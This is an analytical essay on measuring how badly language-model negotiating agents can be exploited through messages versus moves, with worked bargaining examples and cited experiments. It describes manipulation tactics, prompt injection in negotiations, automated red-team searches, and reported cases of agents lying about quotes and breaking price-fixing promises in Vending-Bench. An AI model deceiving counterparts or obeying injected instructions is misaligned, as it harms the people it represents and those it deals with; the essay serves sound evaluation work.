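# Exploitation Through Messages and Exploitation Through Moves in Games with Communication

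## Games with communication and what exploitability measures

In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a fixed strategy does against an opponent who knows it and plays to beat it. The measure is well suited to games such as poker, where players can hurt each other only through their bets. In a negotiation, players also talk, and a player can lose money if talk leads them to agree to something they should have turned down. Game theory models such situations as games with communication, in which players can send each other messages as well as make the choices that determine who gets what.

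In a small bargaining game, two parties can split 100 between them. Each pays a cost of 30 only if they make a deal (say, the cost of doing the work that the 100 pays for). One party, the opponent, proposes a single split. The other, the agent, accepts or refuses, and refusal leaves both with zero. If the agent's share is *s*, a deal is worth *s* − 30 to the agent and 70 − *s* to the opponent, so any deal creates a total surplus of 40 over no deal. The agent's reservation price, the share below which it does better without a deal, is 30.

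The agent sensibly accepts any share of at least 30 and refuses anything lower, unless it first hears a certain argument. It then accepts as little as 5. With a share of 5 and a cost of 30, it ends at −25, which is 25 worse than if it had refused. The opponent keeps 95 and ends at 65.

The offer, the acceptance and the refusal are *moves*, actions that enter the payoffs directly. The argument is a *message*. If the offer and the answer stay the same, both parties get the same payoffs whether or not anybody argued, so the argument matters only because it can affect the agent's answer. Some real actions are harder to classify. The argument is also *cheap talk*, meaning that it is free to send, not binding and not verifiable. Cheap talk can still have large effects. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, note that it can influence outcomes even among perfectly rational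 players. They built a four-player contest for territory, similar to the board game Risk, for language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model decides what to do. The game does not enforce promises. Their standard agents won 22.2% of games when they could talk privately with rivals and 12.3% when the experimenters excluded them from those talks.

The *base game* is the game with moves only, here an offer and an answer. The *extended game* is the same game with message stages added, here one stage in which the opponent may send a message before making its offer. The payoffs depend on the moves in the same way in both games, but the agent's *policy* changes. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next message or move from everything it has seen. In the base game the agent sees only a number, so its policy is a list of the shares it accepts. In the extended game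 it sees a text and a number, and it may answer the same number differently after different texts. The weakness for the argument exists only in the extended game, so studying the agent's play in the base game would not reveal it.

### Best response and exploitability

*Approximate exploitability* (2020), a paper on measuring the weaknesses of programs in large games, explains that fixing one player's policy leaves an environment with a single decision-maker, and that the *best response* is the optimal policy in that environment. This is the strategy that earns the opponent the most. Against the agent above, the best response in the base game is to offer 30, which earns the opponent 40. An offer of 31 would earn 39, and the agent would refuse 29. In the extended game, the best response is to make the argument and offer 5, which earns the opponent 65.

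For two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, exploitability has a standard definition. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) states it from the opponent's side, as the payoff of the best response minus what the opponent would get in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. From the agent's side the same quantity is

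exploitability(π) = *v* − min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

Here π is the agent's policy, σ runs over all the opponent's strategies, *u* is the agent's expected payoff, and *v* is the value of the game, the agent's equilibrium payoff. The two versions agree because the opponent's payoffs are the agent's with the sign reversed. The opponent earns −min *u* with a best response and −*v* in equilibrium, so the difference is *v* − min *u*.

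In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is zero. Suppose a player plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's worst expected payoff is −0.25 and its exploitability is 0.25.

### Which payoff to measure from

Bargaining is not zero-sum. In the 100-split, a deal creates 40 that is lost if the offer is refused. This complicates *v*, because the agent's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game but differs between equilibria of the 100-split. Suppose the agent refuses anything below 50 and the opponent offers 50. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the agent earns 20. The same reasoning works for any threshold from 30 to 70, so the agent's equilibrium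 payoff could be anything from 0 to 40.

In a general-sum game (one where gains and losses need not cancel), an agent's measured exploitability depends on which reference payoff replaces *v*. An agent that accepts 30 or more and ignores arguments can end with nothing. That is 40 less than it would get in its best equilibrium, 20 less than in an even split, and the same as in the equilibrium where the opponent takes the whole surplus. Each of these comparisons is correct, so a reader can learn very little from an exploitability figure unless the reference payoff is given with it.

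The sensible default baseline is the *security value*, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In the 100-split it is zero. Always refusing guarantees zero, and no policy guarantees more, because the opponent can always offer 30 or less. The security value doesn't depend on a judgment about which equilibrium is fair or likely. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals *v*, so the older formula is a special case. In the extended version of the 100-split, the security value is still zero, since an agent can ignore the messages it receives. Measured against this baseline, the agent with the weakness for one argument has an exploitability of 25, although a silent opponent could never push its payoff below zero.

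This is a lenient standard. An agent that refuses every offer has an exploitability of zero but never earns anything. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) contains a similar warning about Diplomacy, a seven-player board game ("no-press" means that the players may not talk). Agents could get a low exploitability score without being strong at the game if they all played prearranged moves and united against anyone who deviated. The obvious remedy is to also report what the agent earns against ordinary opponents. Anyone who thinks that an agent left with none of a surplus of 40 has been exploited can set the reference at 20, provided they state this choice.

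In some test games, a player cannot score below its security value. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had language models bargain over matters such as a monthly rent, with private payoff tables and public messages. Failing to agree paid 0, and agreements paid between 0 and 1. A model talked into the worst possible deal therefore scored no lower than one that walked out. The 100-split includes a cost of 30 to make a bad deal worse than none. Davidson and colleagues did recognize that the choice of opponent matters, because a model's results against copies of itself can make it look better than it is if other models would take advantage of its willingness to cooperate.

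The agent's loss and the opponent's gain also need to be reported separately. They are equal in a zero-sum game but can differ in the 100-split. Relative to no deal, the agent loses 25 and the opponent gains 65 when the opponent makes the argument and then offers 5. If the opponent instead says nothing and offers 30, the opponent gains 40 and the agent loses nothing. Reporting only the opponent's gain would therefore make a policy that never falls below its guarantee look badly exploited.

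With more players, the gap between the exploiter's gain and each opponent's loss can widen. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports exploitability as the score of a trained exploiter, which took at least 42% against six copies of a program called SearchBot-clone. This figure is a lower bound because the trained exploiter may not have found the true best response. Scores add up to 100% across the seven players, so an even share is about 14% and the exploiter gained about 28 points. The six copies lost an average of fewer than 5 points each.

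The opponent that earns the most is not always the one that does the most harm. Language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so suppose the agent accepts 5 only one time in ten after the argument. An opponent that wants money earns 6.5 on average by arguing and offering 5, and 40 by offering 30 without arguing. Its best response is therefore not to argue, which leaves the agent at zero. Arguing becomes more profitable only if it works more than about 62% of the time. An opponent that wants to do damage argues anyway and costs the agent 2.5 on average. Exploitability is therefore 2.5 when the opponent is chosen to be worst for the agent, while a test that measured only the agent's result against the best response would show zero.

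### Agents that bargain for people

Language-model agents have begun to bargain for people over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each agent then got $100 to spend and haggled in ordinary language without consulting the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

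Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Participants did not seem to notice the difference, rating the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale with fair in the middle.

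The figures don't establish whether the people with Haiku were exploited. A seller who gets $2.68 less may still get well above the lowest price they would take, in which case they have lost surplus without falling below their security value. The figures are also averages over ordinary counterparts, in a market that Anthropic says it did not make especially adversarial. They don't separate the effect of words from the effect of moves either. When a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, Opus had opened at $60 and Haiku at $40, so much of the gap existed before any haggling.

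The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), came closer to a game with known payoffs. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents traded the books on an open floor. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could score what each agent obtained. They then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, writes that there were 201 participants. Instructions to be ruthless raised scores by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moving from Haiku to Opus raised them by six times as much. Project Deal had likewise found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. A person with a weak agent apparently cannot make up much of the difference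 by telling it to be tough.

Opponents don't cause every shortfall on such a scale. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to this sort of missing information. Some of the more cooperative agents also knowingly took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Nobody tricked these agents, but a counterpart who knew they were willing to give way could exploit that with a sad story about somebody left without a book.

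Outside these friendly markets, agents have already lost more than surplus. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* described how Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The agent would have done better to refuse every customer, so it is in the same position as the agent that accepts 5. Language models also seem quick to accept proposals. In the territory game of O'Neill and colleagues, human players accepted a proposal without a counteroffer in 56.3% of negotiations, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 79.8%.

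Such encounters will probably become common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that dealings between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well. Colliander reports that the company has consulted law firms about how its agents should negotiate and is weighing, among other things, how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. In the 100-split, the agent that believes the argument loses 25, and an agent that treats every offer as a trick gives up the 20 it would have earned from an even split.

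## What makes an action a message rather than a move

In the 100-split, it is easy to tell the argument from the offer. Real negotiations are full of actions that look like both, so the distinction needs an exact test. An action is a message if, with every move held fixed, changing it changes nobody's payoff. If *x* is the full list of moves that the players make and *m* is the full list of messages, the test requires that

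*u*ᵢ(*x*, *m*) = *u*ᵢ(*x*, *m*′)

for every player *i*, every possible list of moves *x*, and every two lists of messages *m* and *m*′.

The word "possible" makes a refused offer count as a move, because the offer would have changed the payoffs if the agent had accepted. Without that word, a refused offer would count as a message, since offers of 5 and 30 both leave everybody with zero when the agent refuses. The test also holds the players' moves fixed, not their policies. If it held the agent's policy fixed, the argument would count as a move, because it changes the payoffs by turning a refusal of 5 into an acceptance.

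Economists have made a similar distinction. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying, deception and damage in strategic settings. In its basic model, a sender knows something that the receiver does not. The message can directly affect the sender's payoff but not the receiver's. The test used here is stricter, because a message must not directly affect anyone's payoff.

### Offers, promises and threats

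A non-binding offer is a message. If the opponent remarks that it could go up to 45 and then formally offers 20, the payoffs depend on the 20. Some test environments separate messages from moves. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf. In each turn, the agent produces a text and one structured action, such as proposing, accepting or rejecting. In the territory game of O'Neill and colleagues, a promise of help is only a message, while a "support" action sends troops to another player's territory.

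Even with such a design, the answer can depend on who counts as a player. The counterparty in Liu's benchmark is a script that changes its offers when it detects certain disclosures in the agent's text. If the script is a player, its offers are moves and the agent's text is a message, but if the script is part of the environment, the text directly affects the payoffs and is itself a move. The first reading seems more natural, since the script stands in for a bargainer.

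A binding opening offer is a move, but it can also anchor the other side by pulling its later judgments towards the first number it hears. Suppose the 100-split has an opening round and a final round. The agent refuses low opening offers and normally holds out for 45 in the final round, but after an opening offer of 5 it settles for 20, which is 10 below its cost. The agent has the same weakness and the same exploitability whether or not the opening offer is binding, but the talk-induced loss differs. If the offer is binding, a silent opponent can make it and cause the loss, so the talk-induced loss is zero. If the opening figure is only a remark, a silent opponent cannot make it, so the talk-induced loss is 10.

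A move can mislead a player even when it gives them no number to anchor on. Sobel discusses an example by Ettinger and Jehiel in which two players, Row and Column, play the same zero-sum game twice. Row chooses up or down while Column chooses left or right, and Column pays Row an amount that depends on both choices.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Column thinks there is an even chance that Row is a simple type who always plays up, and wrongly believes that a clever Row plays up only half the time in any round. In the first round, a clever Row plays up, Column plays left, and Column pays 5. Column now puts the chance of the simple type at 2/3 and the chance of another up at 5/6. Right is Column's better choice whenever the chance of up exceeds 7/9, so Column plays right. Row plays down, and Column pays 7, for a total of 12. Mixing left and right in the best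 proportions would have limited Column's expected total to about 7.8. The first-round up earned Row money and also misled Column about the second round. Sobel treats it as the message when he analyses the second round, whose payoffs do not directly depend on it.

A promise is a message if nothing enforces it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a contest called Vending-Bench Arena in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location. The agents may collaborate and trade, but each is scored alone. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July 2026 run in which every agent was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately broke its promise by cutting its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's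 water sales fell to zero overnight.

The promise was a message and the price of $2.14 was a move. A silent rival could also have charged $2.14, so the promise did harm only to the extent that it kept the others at $2.15. We can't tell from the episode what they would have charged without it. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management answered every report by saying it might or might not act, and it never intervened, so the complaint was also a message. If management had been ready to impose fines, both the complaint and the original promise could have been moves.

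Threats work the same way. Saying "take it or I walk away" is a message, and walking away is a move. An opponent can turn a threat into a move by committing itself, for example by signing a contract to pay a third party 50 if it settles for less than 90. Signing is a move because the contract changes what a deal at 60 is worth to the opponent, even if the opponent never has to pay. Whether an agent should believe a threat or promise without such a commitment is a separate question that depends on the speaker's incentives.

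### Evidence, costly signals, silence and false rules

Verifiable evidence can be a message without being cheap talk. Showing a receipt changes nobody's payoff if the later offers and answers stay the same, but the other side can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into the cheap-talk approach and an approach in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie. Whether evidence counts as a message depends on the rules of the game, because some rules give documents a direct effect. If a shop's system automatically refunds anyone who uploads a receipt, uploading it is a move.

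A costly signal is an action that influences others because it is expensive for the sender. The textbook example is a degree that adds nothing to a worker's productivity but convinces employers of the worker's ability. Under the strict test, the degree is a move, because the student pays for it whatever the employers do. Under Sobel's looser condition, it could be a message, because the employer's payoff does not depend on the degree itself. Taken literally, the strict test would leave almost no messages in practice, because even generating a line of text uses computing time that costs money. Experimenters can reasonably ignore such costs when they are tiny compared with the stakes, provided they say so.

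Silence is a message by this test, because choosing it over speech doesn't change the payoffs if the moves are the same. Under Sobel's definitions, silence can be deceptive when the sender could have brought the listener closer to the truth by speaking.

Delay is different because it can use up something valuable. If the sum to be divided shrinks every hour, waiting is a move. Negotiations in Liu's benchmark have a deadline of ten turns, so an agent that uses a turn to talk has one fewer in which to make a proposal. This doesn't change the payoff for any given list of moves, but it makes some lists impossible. The test must therefore also require that changing a message leaves the same moves available to everyone.

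The last hard case is text presented as a rule of the game or an instruction from the organiser. Suppose the opponent writes that, under the rules of the exercise, each refusal reduces the agent's payoff by 50. The claim is false and doesn't change the payoffs, so the text is a message. If the organiser had introduced this penalty, the game would have changed. Someone who knows the payoff rule can easily tell the two situations apart, but the agent may see only similar text in both.

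The same words or the same number can be a message under one protocol and a move under another, and some actions are both at once. A figure for talk-induced loss means little unless the reader knows the protocol, including which offers are binding, how delay affects payoffs and whether anyone enforces promises.

### Lying, deceiving and persuading

A message can harm its listener without being a lie. Sobel defines a *lie* as a message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, regardless of how the listener reacts. He cites a study by Coleman and Kay in which people judged eight short stories, and the speaker's belief mattered more to whether they called a statement a lie than its actual falsity or any intention to deceive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, which often misremember prices. It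 counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

*Deception* concerns what the listener comes to believe. A message *m* is deceptive if the speaker had another message *n* available that would have left the listener closer to the truth. Sobel defines "closer" by comparing the listener's beliefs after each message, written μ(· | *m*) and μ(· | *n*). The message *m* is deceptive if

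μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the truth no chance at all, and the listener would have given the truth some chance after *n*. In other words, *m* leaves the listener with a diluted version of the beliefs that *n* would have produced, and everything added in the dilution is false.

A message is *persuasive* if it leads the listener to act differently from how it would have acted on its prior information. Persuasion can help the listener. A message is *damaging* if another available message would have led the listener to a decision with a higher payoff. Of these ideas, damage is the closest to exploitability, but the baselines differ. Sobel's baseline is the best alternative message the speaker could have sent, while the baseline for talk-induced loss is a silent opponent. A seller who reveals half of what it knows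 may do damage in Sobel's sense and still leave the buyer better off than if the seller had said nothing.

A small change to the 100-split shows how a true statement can hurt the agent. Suppose the agent doesn't know how much the work will cost it and considers 0, 30 and 60 equally likely. The average is 30, so it still refuses any share below 30. The opponent knows that the cost is 30 and truthfully says that it is not 60. The agent now expects a cost of 15, the average of 0 and 30, so it accepts an offer of 20 and ends at −10. If the opponent had said nothing, the agent would have refused the offer and ended at zero.

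This statement raised the agent's belief in the correct figure from one third to one half, but it was still deceptive because the opponent could have given the exact cost. Sobel notes that other researchers call deceiving with true statements "paltering". The agent's mistake is *credulity*, which means relying on a claim one cannot check more than the speaker's incentives justify. A warier agent would have wondered why the opponent ruled out one number when it could have named the right one.

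Suppose opponents always state half the true cost and the agent knows it. An opponent who says 15 is lying, but the agent doubles the figure to 30 and correctly refuses the offer of 20. Inflated letters of recommendation work the same way when every reader discounts them, and Sobel mentions "puffery" as a name for such claims. An agent that ignores all messages is equally safe from lies. A filter that removed every false statement from a negotiation would therefore block some harmless talk and let through the true statement that cost the agent 10.

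### Three routes from talk to loss

Talk can leave an agent worse off by giving it a false belief about the world, by causing it to misunderstand the rules or its own payoffs, or by getting it to reveal information that the opponent then uses in ordinary moves.

False beliefs about the world are the most familiar of these. In one of Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 and was refused, then told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The competitor matched the invented quote. Matching a real quote might have been good business, so the competitor may have reasoned well from a false premise. It presumably gave up some profit, but the match does not show that it sold below its reservation price. The broken price floor in the Arena is another example, except that the false belief was about what a rival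 would do next.

An agent can also have all the facts it needs and be talked out of using them. In the original 100-split, the agent knows that its cost is 30, and nothing it could learn about the opponent would make a share of 5 worth accepting. An agent that accepts 5 must have misjudged its own payoffs or what the rules allow. Some counterparties in Liu's benchmark encourage this kind of error by inventing a legal or policy limit on what they can pay, or by falsely denying that the agent can appeal to anyone higher up. Anthropic's account of Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop for its staff, probably contains another case. Employees goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A shopkeeper needs to know only its own costs to see that such a sale loses money.

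This second kind of error is easy to miss in theoretical work, where players normally know what game they are playing. It matters a lot for language models, which learn the rules from text and then receive more text from their opponents.

With disclosure, by contrast, the agent is harmed by its own message. Suppose the opponent in the 100-split does not know the agent's cost and would have offered an even split. It asks for the agent's lowest acceptable share, and the agent truthfully answers 30. The opponent offers 30 and the agent accepts, ending with zero instead of 20. Nobody lied, the agent believed nothing false, and accepting 30 was reasonable once it was the only offer. Liu's scripted counterparty also offers exactly the limit that the agent reveals and refuses to move from it, which wiped out the entire gain of an otherwise careful rule-based agent. Liu notes that this is harsher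 than how today's language models behave, since they often fail to use such information.

The agent in this example loses surplus but does not fall below its security value. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who reveals its next throw is certain to lose the round, which leaves it 1 below its security value.

A single tactic can combine these routes. In Vending-Bench Arena, the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human aliases, so they could not tell which model was behind which name. An opponent could pose as a teammate, ask for a rival's pricing plan, and then undercut it. The rival would first be misled about who was asking and would then lose money through an ordinary price cut. Sobel's definition of damage does not cover the price cut, because it concerns harm to a listener from what the listener hears.

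### When a message takes over the agent

Language models receive both instructions and conversation as text, so an opponent can put an instruction in its message, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the person the agent represents. This is called prompt injection. Liu treats it as one more tactic an opponent can use. The 17 models in the study followed the injected instruction in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one.

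One view is that the injected text is exploitation within the game, because it is one more input to a policy that has not changed. The policy would always have accepted in response to this input, just as the agent in the 100-split was always susceptible to one argument. The person who relied on the agent loses the same amount either way. Leaving such messages out would give too high a score to an agent that obeys anyone who writes to it.

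On the other view, the takeover replaces one of the players. A game has two sides with their own aims, but after a successful injection the opponent in effect chooses the moves for both, which is different from exploiting a weakness in how the other side plays. The remedy may also differ, since an agent that falls for a bad argument needs better judgment, while one that obeys pasted commands may need software that tracks who wrote each piece of text.

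Whether a loss caused by text counts toward an agent's exploitability depends largely on how the text reaches the agent. If the opponent breaks into the system and rewrites the agent's standing instructions, the policy has changed, and a formula that holds the policy fixed no longer applies. If the same words arrive as an ordinary message, the policy is unchanged and the loss belongs in its exploitability. The first view is therefore better for anyone who wants to know how much an agent could lose in actual use.

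The second view still supports reporting an additional figure that excludes takeovers, since two agents with the same worst loss may need quite different repairs. Deciding what to exclude is difficult. A message claiming that the organiser wants both sides to accept the first offer is both a false statement about the rules and an instruction, and an agent might accept the offer because it believed the statement or because it obeyed the instruction.

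## Whether exploitability defined over actions covers losses caused by talk

Exploitability takes the worst case over everything an opponent can do, and talking is one of the things it can do. This suggests that the usual definition already covers losses caused by talk. The argument has three premises:

1. A game tree can include message stages.
2. In such a tree, messages are actions.
3. Exploitability takes the worst case over every strategy the opponent can build from its actions.

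If these are true, the definition counts the 25 that the agent in the 100-split loses to the argument.

Premise 1 is almost as old as game theory. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), John Nash proposed that when players can communicate and form coalitions, their negotiation should be modelled as part of a larger game, with each step an ordinary choice. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, treat a job interview this way. Sally first says something to a company, and the company then decides which of two jobs to give her. They point out that Sally chooses what to say from a very large set, which includes all reasonably short utterances in English.

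Exploitability is still defined over a set this large, but it is hard to calculate. If a message is 200 tokens (word pieces) long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^1000 possible messages. That number is finite, so one of them must be the most damaging. *Approximate exploitability* estimates that two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points and describes an exact calculation there as intractable. If messages can be any length, there may be no worst one, only a series of worse and worse ones. The minimum in the formula then becomes a limit, which exists as long as payoffs are bounded.

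Premise 2 follows from the definition of a game tree. Each action extends the history of play, and the game assigns payoffs to complete histories. An action need not affect payoffs, so two histories can differ only in what somebody said and have the same payoffs. Premise 3 is the standard formula, which takes the minimum over all the opponent's strategies.

The argument works. But its conclusion is about exploitability in the extended game, and most published scores measure something narrower.

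### Scores that leave out the talk

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each throw at random with equal chances, but truthfully reveals its next throw if anyone asks. In the base game its exploitability is zero, the best possible score. In an extended game that allows questions, an opponent can ask and win every round, so the player's exploitability is 1. The base-game calculation is correct for a game in which nobody can ask.

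Calculating exploitability more accurately doesn't make it cover losses caused by talk. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and it computes best responses exactly instead of estimating them from samples. But they are exact only for the game tree the researchers supply, so if the tree has no message stages, the score can't include losses caused by messages. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a language model reads a random payoff table, proposes how often each player should choose each option, and is scored on how close the proposal is to equilibrium. A model could do this perfectly and still be persuaded to accept 5 in the 100-split.

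Other tests include talk but draw the opponents from a short list. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, compared nine language model variants and some simpler strategies. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability, while a rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had every model bargain with every other in both roles. This shows which models lead their opponents into deals worse than no deal. The negotiator trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) held up against several hostile personas. These tests can find weaknesses, but they can't show that an agent has none, because an opponent not on the list might do more damage.

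Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, came closer to the extended game by writing dialogue as a game tree. A player chose an instruction from a menu, such as using an assertive or a submissive tone, and a language model then wrote the message. In a game about trading fruit, players who followed the computed equilibrium could gain only 0.009 on average by switching to another item on the menu. This figure doesn't cover gains from better wording, because players chose only a tone and the exact words were left to chance. An opponent who could choose to be "assertive" but couldn't choose its argument might never find the one that makes the agent accept 5. Gemp and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adds new instructions, which produced "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". They acknowledge that a finite search can never explore all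 of language.

An opponent that adapts can earn much more than a fixed one. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the 100-split in which both sides could talk and make proposals for up to ten turns. At first, the opponent earned between 20.25 and 22 on average against each of six target models, which is close to an even split. An automated search then looked for instructions that would earn the opponent more. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's average rose to 65, and the target ended at −25. A test with only the original opponent would have missed this weakness.

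### Defining talk-induced loss

The search in that experiment could improve both the opponent's offers and its messages, so the increase from 20.5 to 65 does not isolate the effect of talk. Isolating that effect requires comparing two worst cases.

Let Σ be the set of all opponent strategies in the extended game, and let Σ₀ be the strategies of silent opponents, who can make any moves but send no messages. As before, *u*(π, σ) is the agent's expected payoff. Let *r* be the reference payoff. The worst loss against all opponents is

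*L*(π) = *r* − min over σ in Σ of *u*(π, σ)

and the worst loss against silent opponents is

*L*₀(π) = *r* − min over σ in Σ₀ of *u*(π, σ).

Talk-induced loss is the difference:

*T*(π) = *L*(π) − *L*₀(π) = min over σ in Σ₀ of *u*(π, σ) − min over σ in Σ of *u*(π, σ).

The reference payoff cancels. The difference is never negative, because an opponent who is free to talk can also choose to say nothing.

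In the 100-split, a silent opponent earns at most 40 and leaves the agent with 0, while one who makes the argument and offers 5 earns 65 and leaves the agent with −25. Talk therefore causes a loss of 25, whichever reference payoff is used.

| Reference payoff | Worst loss, all opponents | Worst loss, silent opponents | Talk-induced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deal) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 (even split) | 45 | 20 | 25 |
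| 40 (agent's best equilibrium) | 65 | 40 | 25 |

The reference payoff cancels only if both losses use the same one. Measuring the full loss from no deal and the silent loss from an even split would give a meaningless difference of 25 − 20 = 5.

The silent opponent must also play the extended game, with the message channel open but unused, because removing the channel would change what the agent sees and perhaps how it behaves. A silent opponent can still read what the agent writes. The rock-paper-scissors player's worst loss is 1 whether it announces each throw unprompted or waits to be asked. If it announces each throw unprompted, a silent opponent can beat it every time, so the player's talk-induced loss is zero. If it waits to be asked, its talk-induced loss is 1.

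A talk-induced loss of zero therefore doesn't mean that an agent is safe. An agent that accepts 5 from anybody loses 25 even without talk, so talk adds nothing to its worst loss. For the same reason, GPT-OSS-120B's result of −25 doesn't establish how much of the loss talk caused. If the model would have accepted the same offers in silence, talk caused none of it. That seems unlikely, since the model began with roughly even splits, but only an equally thorough search for a damaging silent opponent could rule it out.

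### Opponents that want to win

The opponent considered so far is the one that hurts the agent most. An opponent that cares only about its own payoff may use talk differently, and the agent may benefit.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a stag hunt devised by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt hare, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose the agent hunts stag only if the opponent has promised to do the same. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

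| | Opponent hunts stag | Opponent hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (agent hunts hare) | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Promise (agent hunts stag) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |

Against a silent opponent, the agent's payoff is at least 7. If the opponent promises to hunt stag and then hunts hare, the agent gets 0, so the loss caused by talk is 7.

Now suppose the opponent wants the highest payoff for itself. Without talk, it hunts hare, because 7 is better than 0. With talk, it promises to hunt stag and keeps the promise, because 9 is better than 8. The agent gets 7 in the first case and 9 in the second, so talk helps it by 2. This is the same agent with the same talk-induced loss of 7. (Whether the agent ought to believe the promise is a separate question, and Aumann thought not, since a hunter would like to be believed whatever it plans to do.)

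An agent can lose much more by breaking its promise. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four language-model agents each broadcast one word before choosing. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Otherwise the stag hunters get 0 and the hare hunters get 3. An agent that breaks its promise while the others keep theirs loses 7, so an opponent trying to score points has good reason to be honest. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes near-perfect cooperation when agents can talk in such games, then examines what happens when one of them is malicious, broadcasting "Stag" but hunting hare throughout a trial.

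The choice of opponent also affects the more general formulas. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* averages what each player could gain by switching to its best response:

*e*(π) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [max over π′ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(π)]

In this formula, *n* is the number of players, π is the list of all their strategies, and π₋ᵢ is the list of strategies for everyone except player *i*. Suppose the opponent in the stag hunt says nothing and hunts hare. It could gain 2 by making a promise and keeping it, while the agent could gain nothing by changing its strategy, so *e* is 1. The positive value correctly indicates that this is not an equilibrium. But the opponent's switch would hardly exploit the agent, since it would also raise the agent's payoff by 2.

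An opponent's average profit can also hide the target's losses. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the target, it lost 13.1 on average, while the optimised opponent earned 39.1, slightly less than the 40 that a silent opponent could earn from a sensible agent. Since each deal creates 40, the combined average of 26 implies that 13 of the 20 negotiations ended in a deal. In those deals, the opponent earned about 60 on average and the target lost about 20. The refusals in the other seven lowered the opponent's average to a level that might look like the result of ordinary hard bargaining.

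A self-interested opponent is probably the more realistic assumption for someone deploying an agent among ordinary buyers and sellers. The worst case is still useful because it holds even if the deployer is wrong about what the opponent wants. For example, a rival firm might accept a small loss to inflict a large one on a competitor's agent.

### Why a loss has no separate talk and move parts

The payoffs in the stag hunt don't divide into damage done by talk and damage done by the opponent's moves, so a talk-induced loss of 7 is not talk's share of the total.

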